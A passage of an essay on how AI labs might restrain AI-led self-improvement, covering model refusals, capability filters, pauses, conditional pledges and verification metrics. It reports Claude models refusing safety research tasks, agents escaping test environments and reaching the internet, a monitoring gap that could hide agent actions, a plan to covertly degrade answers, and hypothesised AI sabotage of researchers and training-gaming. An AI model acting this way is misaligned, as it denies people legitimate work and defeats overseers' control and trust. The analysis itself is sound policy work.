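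Some models already refuse some AI research, though not the research Manheim has in mind. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested whether models would sabotage research tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part, while GPT-5 and the older Opus 4.1 refused much less often. The two newer Claude models refused tasks with a safety-related purpose far more often than general ones. Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help with the institute's own research. In one case it objected to work that involved deception or measuring harmful capabilities, which is a large part of safety research. Badly targeted refusals could slow safety work while capabilities research continues.

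The closest thing to a working lock on capabilities research uses separate filters instead of trained refusals. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Mythos 5 without certain safeguards and Fable 5 for the general public. Fable 5's filters look for requests about building frontier language models, such as work on the systems that spread training across many chips. According to the system card (the safety document published with a model), quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic at first planned to make the model less effective on these requests without telling the user. Willison also reports that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made the limit visible. The apps then passed such requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and told the user.

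Anthropic says it wanted to avoid accelerating other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. The filters restricted others but not Anthropic, whose own staff used Mythos 5 extensively even before its release. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) reports that experts expected the filters to make things harder for Chinese labs.

Fortune (2026) reports that Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, was among the researchers who complained. In a thread that Willison reproduces, he proposed the reverse rule, under which the lab with the best model must not use it for frontier research but everyone else may. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, but he said a lab that does should follow this rule. He claimed that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition. That is wrong, because a close rival could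 use the best model to build a better one. But he is right that Anthropic locked everyone's research except its own.

### Would developers train the reluctance away?

Manheim concedes that companies can keep trying until a model complies, or punish it for refusing. One commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* expects lab leaders to press their researchers to train such objections out of models. Another points out that safety researchers develop methods for making a model do its best work in order to prevent sabotage, and that these methods could also make an unwilling model productive.

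Training the refusals away might be hard. Someone in the same discussion argues that a model that can tell training tasks from real work may learn to comply only in training. That would preserve the refusals only by making the model harder to control in general.

A developer might choose to tolerate open refusals. A commenter replying to the forum writer 1a3orn considers it unacceptable for a model to fake its behaviour or sabotage research, but not for it to decline a task openly. Labs already accept refusals that lose them some customers. But a model that refused capabilities research would slow the lab's own work, and a lab that noticed this reluctance would probably treat it as a fault. Claude already leads enough research at Anthropic to suggest that no such reluctance is holding the company back.

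### Might capable systems hold back by themselves?

Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that developers may not have to install any reluctance. The usual view is that nearly every goal is easier to reach with more ability, so a capable AI would improve itself whatever its goal. Salib, a law professor, replies that a more capable system with different goals would threaten its predecessor for the same reasons that it would threaten people. (He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act, and makes no claim about its inner life.)

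Salib argues that an AI can't be sure of giving its successor the same goal, because a system can learn a different goal from the one its training rewards. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI went on collecting keys it had no use for. A successor trained on its predecessor's reward could also learn a different goal, and the predecessor can't copy its actual goals across because nobody can read them in the weights. An AI that retrains itself runs the same risk. Even exact copies could become rivals if each one's goal refers to its own output.

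Whether an AI system would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the risk of self-improvement, improving itself, and making an improved system share its goals. Three of the six possible orders lead immediately to unlimited self-improvement. Salib thinks the abilities will most likely arrive in the order listed, because each seems to require the previous one and something more. Most people can follow the argument about risk, few can advance AI, and nobody has solved the problem of making an improved system share the original's goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability until someone solves that problem, "at least if AIs have their way".

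Salib also expects AI systems to handle their own collective-action problem better than labs handle theirs. The systems could show one another their code, exact copies could predict one another's choices, and there would be few of them at first. They might also stop human researchers by corrupting data or adding bugs. No lab could safely rely on such sabotage for protection, because it would look the same as sabotage for any other purpose.

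There are several good objections, most of which readers raised in reply to Manheim. A system might find careful ways to improve, such as choosing better material to learn from, that leave its goals mostly intact. It might be just clever enough to solve the problem of goals, which people can't. It might also reason, as the labs do, that if it refuses, another company's AI will go ahead. One reply to the last objection is that more capable systems should be more certain about the danger and better at coordinating, so they may be able to hold back together even though people don't.

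The more important limit for the labs today is that Salib's argument covers only systems that pursue goals of their own. He excludes tool-like AI that people use to improve AI. Current research agents work towards aims that their human supervisors set, so they are closer to tools. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up therefore doesn't refute his prediction, but his argument also gives no reason to expect a pause while people direct the work.

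### The developer holds the key

These locks restrain the system, but the developer can remove them. The developer holds the administrator's password, the signing key and the encryption key, decides what counts as sufficient evidence, and controls the training. This is usually right, because someone has to be able to repair mistakes. But the developer also gains from faster self-modification. A lock can stop an agent from acting against the lab's wishes, but it doesn't solve the problem in a race, which is that the lab itself wants to go faster.

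A lock on a running system also leaves its successor unprotected. A model that cannot change its own files can still write the code that trains the next model, and staff can run that code elsewhere. Even a perfect lock would therefore fail to prevent most of the self-modification at the labs. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests a chain of guarantees, in which each system helps build a successor only if the successor carries the same guarantee. As the paper says, developers can't yet reliably steer one model's behaviour, and steering many generations is presumably harder. If one generation lost the guarantee, it would no longer require it of the next.

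A lab that adopts a lock slows its own research, while everyone shares the added safety. Rivals also can't easily see the lock, because they can test a released model but can't inspect the permissions on a lab's internal servers. Proving to outsiders that a lock is in place is itself a hard problem.

### An example with three labs

Suppose three labs can each lock their research code so that a human must carefully approve every change an AI system writes. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each lock is worth 2 to every lab because it reduces the danger of a shared disaster, but the lab that adopts it also loses 3.

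| Number of other labs that lock | This lab's payoff if it locks | This lab's payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |

A lab that locks its code gives up 3, and each of the three labs, including that one, gains 2, for a total benefit of 6. Whatever the others do, a lab is therefore better off by 1 if it leaves its code unlocked. Each lab would most like the other two to lock while it does not. As a result, all three leave their code unlocked and get 0, although each would get 3 if they all locked.

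A lab that can see the other two labs' locks still does better without its own if they would keep theirs on regardless. The result changes if each lab also keeps its lock on only while the others do. A lab that unlocks then soon faces two unlocked rivals, so it has to choose between 3 for keeping its lock and 0 for removing it.

The checks don't have to be perfect. If the other labs discover a breach with probability q and unlock at once, a cheating lab's expected payoff is 4 × (1 − q), which is less than the 3 it gets from universal locking when q is above 25%. The checks have to be better if locking reduces each lab's payoff more. With a reduction of 5, universal locking gives each lab only 1, so the chance of discovery has to be above 75%.

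Two labs might also make an agreement without the third. At a cost of 3, each would get 1, which is better than the 0 they get when nobody locks, while the third would get 4 without locking. The third would have no reason to join unless the other two agreed to lock only if it did too. At a cost of 5, the two would lose 1 each, so only an agreement among all three would leave them better off than having no locks.

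The example is too pessimistic in one way. In practice, much of a lab's loss from locking its code comes from falling behind rivals, and that loss shrinks when they lock theirs too. If the loss fell from 3 to 1 once the other two had locked, the last lab would get 5 by joining them and 4 by staying out. It would then join without any threat, provided it believed the others' locks were real.

### Locks that pay for themselves

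A lab will adopt a lock without any agreement if it gains more from the lock than it loses. In the three-lab example, the lock must give the lab a benefit of more than 1 in addition to its share of the common safety.

A lab has strong commercial reasons to improve its protection against theft whatever its rivals do, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. The thief can also remove the safeguards. Anthropic counts security against weight theft among its protections for Mythos 5, but admits that a very capable state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biology abilities without safeguards.

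Locks on test results also benefit the lab that adopts them. An agent that can alter its own score produces results the lab can't trust, so even a reckless lab would want the separate scoring that *Infinity Machine* uses. The same system stops an agent that reaches its spending limit, which helps the lab control costs. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 had a commercial benefit too, since they made it harder for competitors to use the company's best public model against it.

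These locks make AI safer, but they protect a lab from thieves, rivals and misbehaving agents without slowing its own research. They could still make joint restraint easier. A lab that already uses strict permissions, signed builds and tamper-evident logs for security would have much of what it needs for a mutual lock, and would mainly have to accept slower research.

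## Pauses and conditional pledges by the labs

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic also suggested that it would slow down if its competitors verifiably did, and by the end of November both companies were calling for limits on the whole industry. A lab that pauses alone loses time whatever its rivals do, but it gives up nothing under a conditional pledge until they act, or by calling for rules until someone writes them.

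### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a written promise to unilaterally stop training its AI if it reached a certain level of ability, unless the company could be certain that it would be safe. Semafor reports that Anthropic then replaced this rule with more flexible responses. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

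A board member described the old rule as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. But Anthropic could release itself by rewriting its policy, just as a developer can open a technical lock if it holds the key. The promise also depended only on Anthropic's own models, so the company would have had to keep it even if nobody else stopped.

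Anthropic still makes a looser promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive Dario Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find this out.

### Pauses in training

The pauses of 2026 affected different stages of training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards when it succeeds.

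| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Followed incidents in its own security tests | Outside security tests and the riskier reinforcement learning exercises | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, August | An unreleased model escaped its test environment | Reinforcement learning to prepare models for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
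| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety as part of its August pause. OpenAI's September post, *Path to Astra*, describes the pause's scope. Anthropic described its own summer pause in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

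The September pause is the best documented. An agent in a supposedly offline training environment used a configuration error to get onto the internet, where it contacted another company's chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI had already cut many of the connections a model might escape through, but had kept some for services such as logging. During the pause it set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and they found weaknesses in almost all of these services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents had escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

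OpenAI fixed the flaws and, after a short pause, resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access. OpenAI alone decided when the repairs were good enough. Three weeks later, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses found in an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

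Anthropic's delay had a different origin. Amodei says the company decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

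Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay, because they never saw the original schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. The best evidence that the delay is real comes from a critic, Tech Trenches, which points out that Anthropic's October filing for its share sale had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and that a false statement there would carry legal risk. The filing doesn't show how much work the delay displaced.

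### Whether the pauses limited AI-led research

A lab can pause training while AI systems continue to write its code. Anthropic in the summer and OpenAI in August paused particular exercises and training runs in response to agents that had escaped or attacked outside systems. Neither company presented its pause as a limit on AI R&D automation.

OpenAI's September pause came closer. For 11 days, the company stopped using its most capable models internally with tools, which a model needs to write and run code by itself. OpenAI therefore did without its best research agents for most purposes, although it used agents to test its defences. But the pause was meant to contain the models, and OpenAI resumed this use once containment had improved. The pause did not cover weaker models.

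Anthropic's delay postpones a more capable research assistant, but the current ones stay in use. Experiments can also continue, and they probably use most of Anthropic's research compute, as they reportedly did at OpenAI in 2024. At its recent pace of about 29 points a year on its own capability index, Anthropic would lose only a little over 3 points if all its progress stopped for six weeks. The delay should set it back less than that, though the loss could grow if later models depend on the delayed one.

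Holding back a release may not slow a lab's AI-led research at all, and that research can even speed up during the delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public between February and June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. The delay must also have cost the company sales. Yet its own researchers were already using Mythos Preview in March, while rivals had no access to it and so couldn't distil it.

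OpenAI has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company says that its new safety requirements slow its releases. One requirement could affect research more directly, because a model must now pass a safety review before OpenAI's employees can use it for practical work outside the isolated training environment, as well as before public release. A strict review before internal use would delay a new model's help with developing the next one. OpenAI runs the review itself, and the review checks whether the model is safe to use, so a model that passes can then do as much research as the company likes.

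### A two-week wait before building the next model

Anthropic's new rule is the measure aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days that a qualified agency could extend. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep self-improvement from getting out of control and give people time to study each model.

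Burtsev's model gives a rough idea of the effect. It assumes a half-year development cycle and a gain that doubles each time, so a lead can double every six months at the fastest. Adding Anthropic's 14-day wait to every cycle would slow a strong loop slightly, raising the doubling time to about six and a half months. The proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it noticeably, raising the doubling time to eight or nine months.

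Even these estimates assume that the wait makes the cycle longer. If Anthropic already spends two weeks testing a new model before its researchers use it, the rule adds no delay. Older models can also continue the research in the meantime, so the lab loses only the extra help the new one would have given.

The rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety. This makes sense, since people would otherwise have less help in checking the new model, but it means Anthropic has to decide which work qualifies. Making a model follow complicated instructions more reliably, for example, could count as alignment work but would also make it a better research assistant. Tech Trenches compares the rule to the written instructions that programmers give their coding agents, which the agents sometimes ignore. The comparison is a little unfair, because employees can object or report a breach, but it is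 right that Anthropic, which would gain by breaking the rule, is for now the one enforcing it.

### Whether rivals slowed as well

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began. While Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google released its fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

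These releases are weak evidence about the pace of research, because companies finish most of the work on a model well before releasing it. A rival could have slowed its research in September and still launched a product that month. But no lab appears to have said it was slowing down because another had.

A rival would also have had trouble responding in time. OpenAI announced its second pause in late September and ended it on 1 October, but did not disclose that it had ended until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Another lab that decided to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have spent those three weeks pausing alone. One lab's pause is unlikely to lead to a joint one unless labs know when each other's pauses begin and end.

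Amodei expects good practices to spread in another way, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. Amodei says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practices. Something like this may explain why OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company, though OpenAI may also have had its own reasons after the Hugging Face incident. thezvi welcomes both promises but thinks that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised.

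A practice spreads more easily when it takes little research time. Admitting an evaluator is inconvenient and risks exposing secrets, but it doesn't slow the lab's research. A rival that copied a six-week delay would fall behind every lab that didn't. Recruits may be able to persuade a lab to admit an evaluator, but there is no sign yet that they can persuade it to accept a delay.

### Promises that depend on rivals

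In early June, Anthropic published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown among the frontier labs. According to The Next Web, Anthropic warned in the paper that recursive self-improvement could outpace society's ability to manage the risks, but did not commit to pausing alone. The company would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

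A promise to slow down only if the other labs do protects a cautious lab from the worst outcome, which is to hold back while everyone else races. But if every lab made this promise, they could all keep it either by slowing down together or by carrying on while each waited for the others. To slow down together, they would need an agreed starting date and a way to check on one another. If no lab can verify what its rivals are doing, the condition is never met and no lab has to slow down.

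The condition also gets harder to meet as the number of labs grows. If a lab has four rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A promise to slow down once most of the leading labs had done so would be easier to trigger but riskier for the lab that made it.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called the June statement an "incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric", according to The Executive Brief. He is right that the labs gave up nothing by making it, and a lab that meant to go on racing would still have reason to make such a statement. The statement might still help in an assurance game, but the labs would need better reasons to believe one another. A lab could provide them by giving up something in advance, such as some of its secrecy.

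### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which shares its title with a July open letter by AI employees, tries to turn this general willingness into a plan. Amodei gives two reasons for the change of pace. First, he writes, AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers, but he gives no calculation for this forecast.

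His plan has these steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside reviewers continuing, employee-like access so that they can check its safety practices and promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this is legally difficult and will need government support.
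3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators provide a way to verify that a lab is keeping its word, which the June promise lacked, but they don't limit the pace of research. Anthropic could therefore meet all its September commitments without slowing its research.

Amodei rejects a complete halt, and he thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers would have had no good use for the time. In his view, models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any real extent, so studying them would have taught researchers little about more dangerous systems. He thinks studying today's models would teach them a great deal. Gan's model supports this reasoning, because in it slowing down is worthwhile only if safety researchers learn enough from the extra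 time.

Amodei would like to gain a year or two. How long labs could delay without losing their lead depends on who takes part. Amodei says in his second essay that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One American lab that stopped could therefore lose its lead within a few months. If all of them slowed together, they might have up to a year before Chinese labs caught up, or longer if those labs depend on copying American models. Coordination among democracies could thus gain about a year, but a two-year delay would probably require China's participation.

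The replies were most supportive where they committed a company to the least. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier development should be paced and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety reasons. Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* reports that President Trump rejected new guardrails. His rejection was a serious obstacle because the plan needs government support for its second step and government action for its third. The White House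 Accord later that month set no limit on the pace of development.

### Two calls for common limits

Anthropic and OpenAI both went further on 30 November. Amodei's second essay set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and general pacing of frontier development. He called it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let a model build its successor without human involvement.

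OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limit could rise as safeguards improve, but developers would first have to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to define common thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

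Amodei's waiting period would delay development, but a lab could still eventually reach any level of ability. OpenAI's threshold would apply to the result, so a lab could use as much AI in its research as it liked until it reached the limit. If progress became very fast, labs might reach that limit before anyone had agreed on the next one.

OpenAI also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and it asked its rivals to promise the same. Taken literally, this promise doesn't depend on what they do. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether people were still in control, and Anthropic's experience in February shows how such a promise can change when competition increases.

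OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a disadvantage to competitors, and gave this as a reason for common standards. In its October filing, Anthropic similarly warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Both labs have an interest in making their sacrifices sound large, but their accounts fit the models of the race.

### Warnings, acceleration and a share sale

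Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was speeding up. METR was inside the company when Amodei published his September essay, and it estimated the pace of improvement there at 1.9 times the old rate. Amodei had named this acceleration as his first reason for concern, and METR gave outside support for it, so the finding doesn't prove that he was insincere. It does show that Anthropic's restraint up to then had been too small to offset its gains from AI-led research. The measurements end before the November delay, so they can't show whether the delay made a difference.

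After METR's assessment, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of its pace. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said it would come "in the coming weeks" and cover new safety measures and Anthropic's position under its safety policy. The analysis doesn't appear to have come out by the end of November.

The timing of the warnings has made critics suspicious. Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale on 1 June, published its paper on a coordinated slowdown a few days later, and released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Its shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's second essay. Marcus called the June statement "perfectly timed for the IPO". The shares rose about 7% on the day of the second essay, though Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

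A reputation for caution probably helps Anthropic recruit staff and win customers, and Amodei's account of the race to the top depends on this. The charge that its caution is marketing is therefore partly true, but this doesn't settle whether the warnings are correct or the measures useful. The charge is more persuasive against the June statement, which required no sacrifice, than against the training delay, which the company had already described to investors as a risk. But the delay looks less impressive given that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn.

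Others think the labs want rules to keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that if rules are designed for labs with large legal teams, the incumbents would write the rules and "close the club" behind them. He also complains that Amodei, who says much about controlling AI, doesn't discuss how to control the officials who would regulate it. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, suspects that frontier companies worry about open-weight models because these models threaten their profits.

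This concern is more serious for some proposals than for others. Audits and risk reports cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and a ban on open weights would remove some of the leaders' cheapest competition. A waiting period could have the opposite effect. Anthropic's rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a law with the same scope would slow the leaders while followers caught up. A law that covered every large developer regardless of position would not give newcomers that benefit.

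### Leaving the lead to the least careful

The labs mainly justify not stopping by arguing that less careful developers would take over. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He reasons similarly about companies, arguing that Anthropic can improve the whole industry's behaviour by taking part.

Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the argument with rough numbers. If things go well 80% of the time when Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, but only 60% of the time when someone else does, then stopping alone looks like a bad bet for Anthropic.

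The bet is less clear once Anthropic's chance of winning is included. If the company has a one-in-three chance of being first, staying in the race gives a good outcome about 67% of the time (a third of 80% plus two thirds of 60%). Stopping gives 60% if the other labs behave exactly as before, but they might take more care with one fewer competitor. If that raised their success rate above 67%, Anthropic would do more good by stopping. In Gan's three-lab scenario, almost complete restraint by one lab lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, a much larger change than the 7 points needed here. That scenario is far more pessimistic than Dearnaley's, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they show that the effect on rivals can determine whether stopping is the better choice.

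Participation has other effects that neither calculation includes. Anthropic may spread good safety practices, as Amodei hopes, but it may also push its rivals to move faster, and thezvi objects that a company that races to superintelligence to set an example encourages others to race too. Every lab can also believe it is more careful than the rest, though most of them would be wrong.

The argument also leaves open what Anthropic would do if everyone could stop together. thezvi wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states would no longer be a reason to oppose such a pause, but he could still object that AI brings great benefits and that people can build it safely. If those objections are enough for him to oppose it, he disagrees with supporters of a full pause about how dangerous AI is,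 and reliable checks on rivals wouldn't change his mind.

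## How outsiders could check that a lab is holding back

A lab that promises to slow down if its rivals do needs a way to tell whether they have. Someone has to decide what to measure and then get the figures, most of which belong to companies with good reason to keep them secret.

### What a limit would measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far labs have automated their research and whether people can still oversee it. The measures are meant to inform companies and governments, not to detect cheating. Anyone who wants to base a limit on one of them has to consider how a lab could meet the limit while automating its research as before.

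The share of code that AI writes is not on their list, although labs like to quote it. (Alphabet said that AI wrote 50% of new code at Google in 2026.) A lab can easily measure this share because its systems record who or what submitted each change, but it could also easily evade a limit. Suppose a rule caps the share at 50%, and AI writes 80 of every 100 lines at a lab. The lab could comply by adding 60 lines of other code for every 100, such as settings files generated by ordinary software, while keeping all its AI-written code. Engineers could also submit the AI's work under their own names, or keep experimental code out of the codebase that the rule covers.

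The share of research that AI leads is closer to what matters, but someone has to divide the research into tasks and judge who led each one. If AI leads two projects out of ten, and those two use 80% of the compute, its share is 20% by number of projects or 80% by compute. A lab could also have a person issue a short instruction at every step, so that the AI officially leads nothing. Chan and colleagues suggest records that would make this harder, including lists of what AI systems may do without approval and data from software that tracks how researchers spend their time. If a lab says that people review every change, and its records show an engineer approving 200 changes in an eight-hour day, the engineer spent an average of less than two and a half minutes on each. Staff may reasonably object to having their time tracked.

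People mostly worry about acceleration. An evaluator can measure it by comparing how fast a lab's model scores have risen recently with how fast they rose before, but it takes a while to get a clear answer. At Anthropic's old pace of about 15 index points a year, a lab gains 3.75 points in three months, and at double that pace it gains 7.5. If each score is uncertain by 2 points, the difference between two scores is uncertain by about 2.8, so the extra 3.75 points could easily be chance. After a year the extra gain would be 15 points, which is hard to mistake for chance, but the lab would already have spent that year moving at double speed.

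A lab could make its progress look slower by testing its models with a poor scaffold or by saving improvements for a later model. Its progress could also speed up for innocent reasons, such as buying more chips. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how much less compute a lab needs each year to reach the same score, which largely removes the effect of bigger training runs.

The compute a lab uses for research agents is harder to disguise, since all their work occupies chips and appears on somebody's bill. But an agent that edits training code may run on the same chip, with the same weights, as one that helps a customer, so a lab could record its research agents as customer service, or rent agents through another company. A fixed cap on compute would also allow more work as agents became more efficient. If the compute needed for a given piece of agent work fell by two thirds a year, as the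 training compute for a given level of ability has, the same cap would allow three times as much work after one year and nine times as much after two.

Another of the 14 measures, the share of research spending that goes on compute, is simple to calculate but hard to interpret, because it rises both when AI replaces staff and when chips get more expensive.

Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together because none tracks automation perfectly. The best pair for checking a limit is probably the compute given to research agents and the acceleration of the lab's progress. A lab that hid its agents would still have to explain why its models were improving so fast.

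A waiting period is simpler to check than any of these. Anthropic, for example, now waits 14 days before it uses a new model for capabilities research. A checker only has to find out whether research agents ran on the new weights before the period ended and, because safety work is exempt, what they were working on.

### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set thresholds in their safety policies for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's is in its July 2026 policy, according to a summary by Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in her own name. OpenAI's are in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's are in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have revised theirs since.

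| Lab | Threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company observes or expects progress at twice the rate, plausibly because of AI | The fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI surpasses human research scientists, or the lab makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time for several months | The pace of 2024 |
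| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster | Historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar total cost | The human team |

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate. That pace is on the edge of Anthropic's own threshold and far below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's threshold uses the word "substantially", so whether the same pace would cross it depends on how that word is interpreted. If a joint agreement let each lab use its own threshold, the labs would be promising quite different things.

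Reaching Anthropic's threshold triggers security and monitoring measures, but the lab can keep accelerating once they are in place. The lab also decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold.

### METR's verdict on the February report

The evidence behind a lab's judgment of a model's risk can be thin. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

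METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes a survey of Anthropic staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. Staff also read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to help rule a safety threshold in or out, and the main question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

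Anthropic followed up with the five participants who had not at first given the reassuring answer, but not with those who had. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but Anthropic gave it only summaries of them.

Even fifteen careful answers would not have shown much. If 18% of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of fifteen would have included none of them about 5% of the time.

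METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the absence of full automation was enough to make the risk low. Progress could still speed up enormously if people only set the direction and AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results. METR recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research, which should show a change earlier. Anthropic's July threshold partly meets this objection because it concerns pace rather than full automation.

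METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Outsiders have no such record for models that a lab keeps to itself, which would be the first to speed up research.

The review was also slow, and METR did not fully control it. METR began on 6 March and published on 8 May, when Anthropic's researchers had already been using the more capable Mythos Preview for weeks. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or make redactions. It did neither, and METR said it wanted to limit future publication reviews to redactions.

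### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

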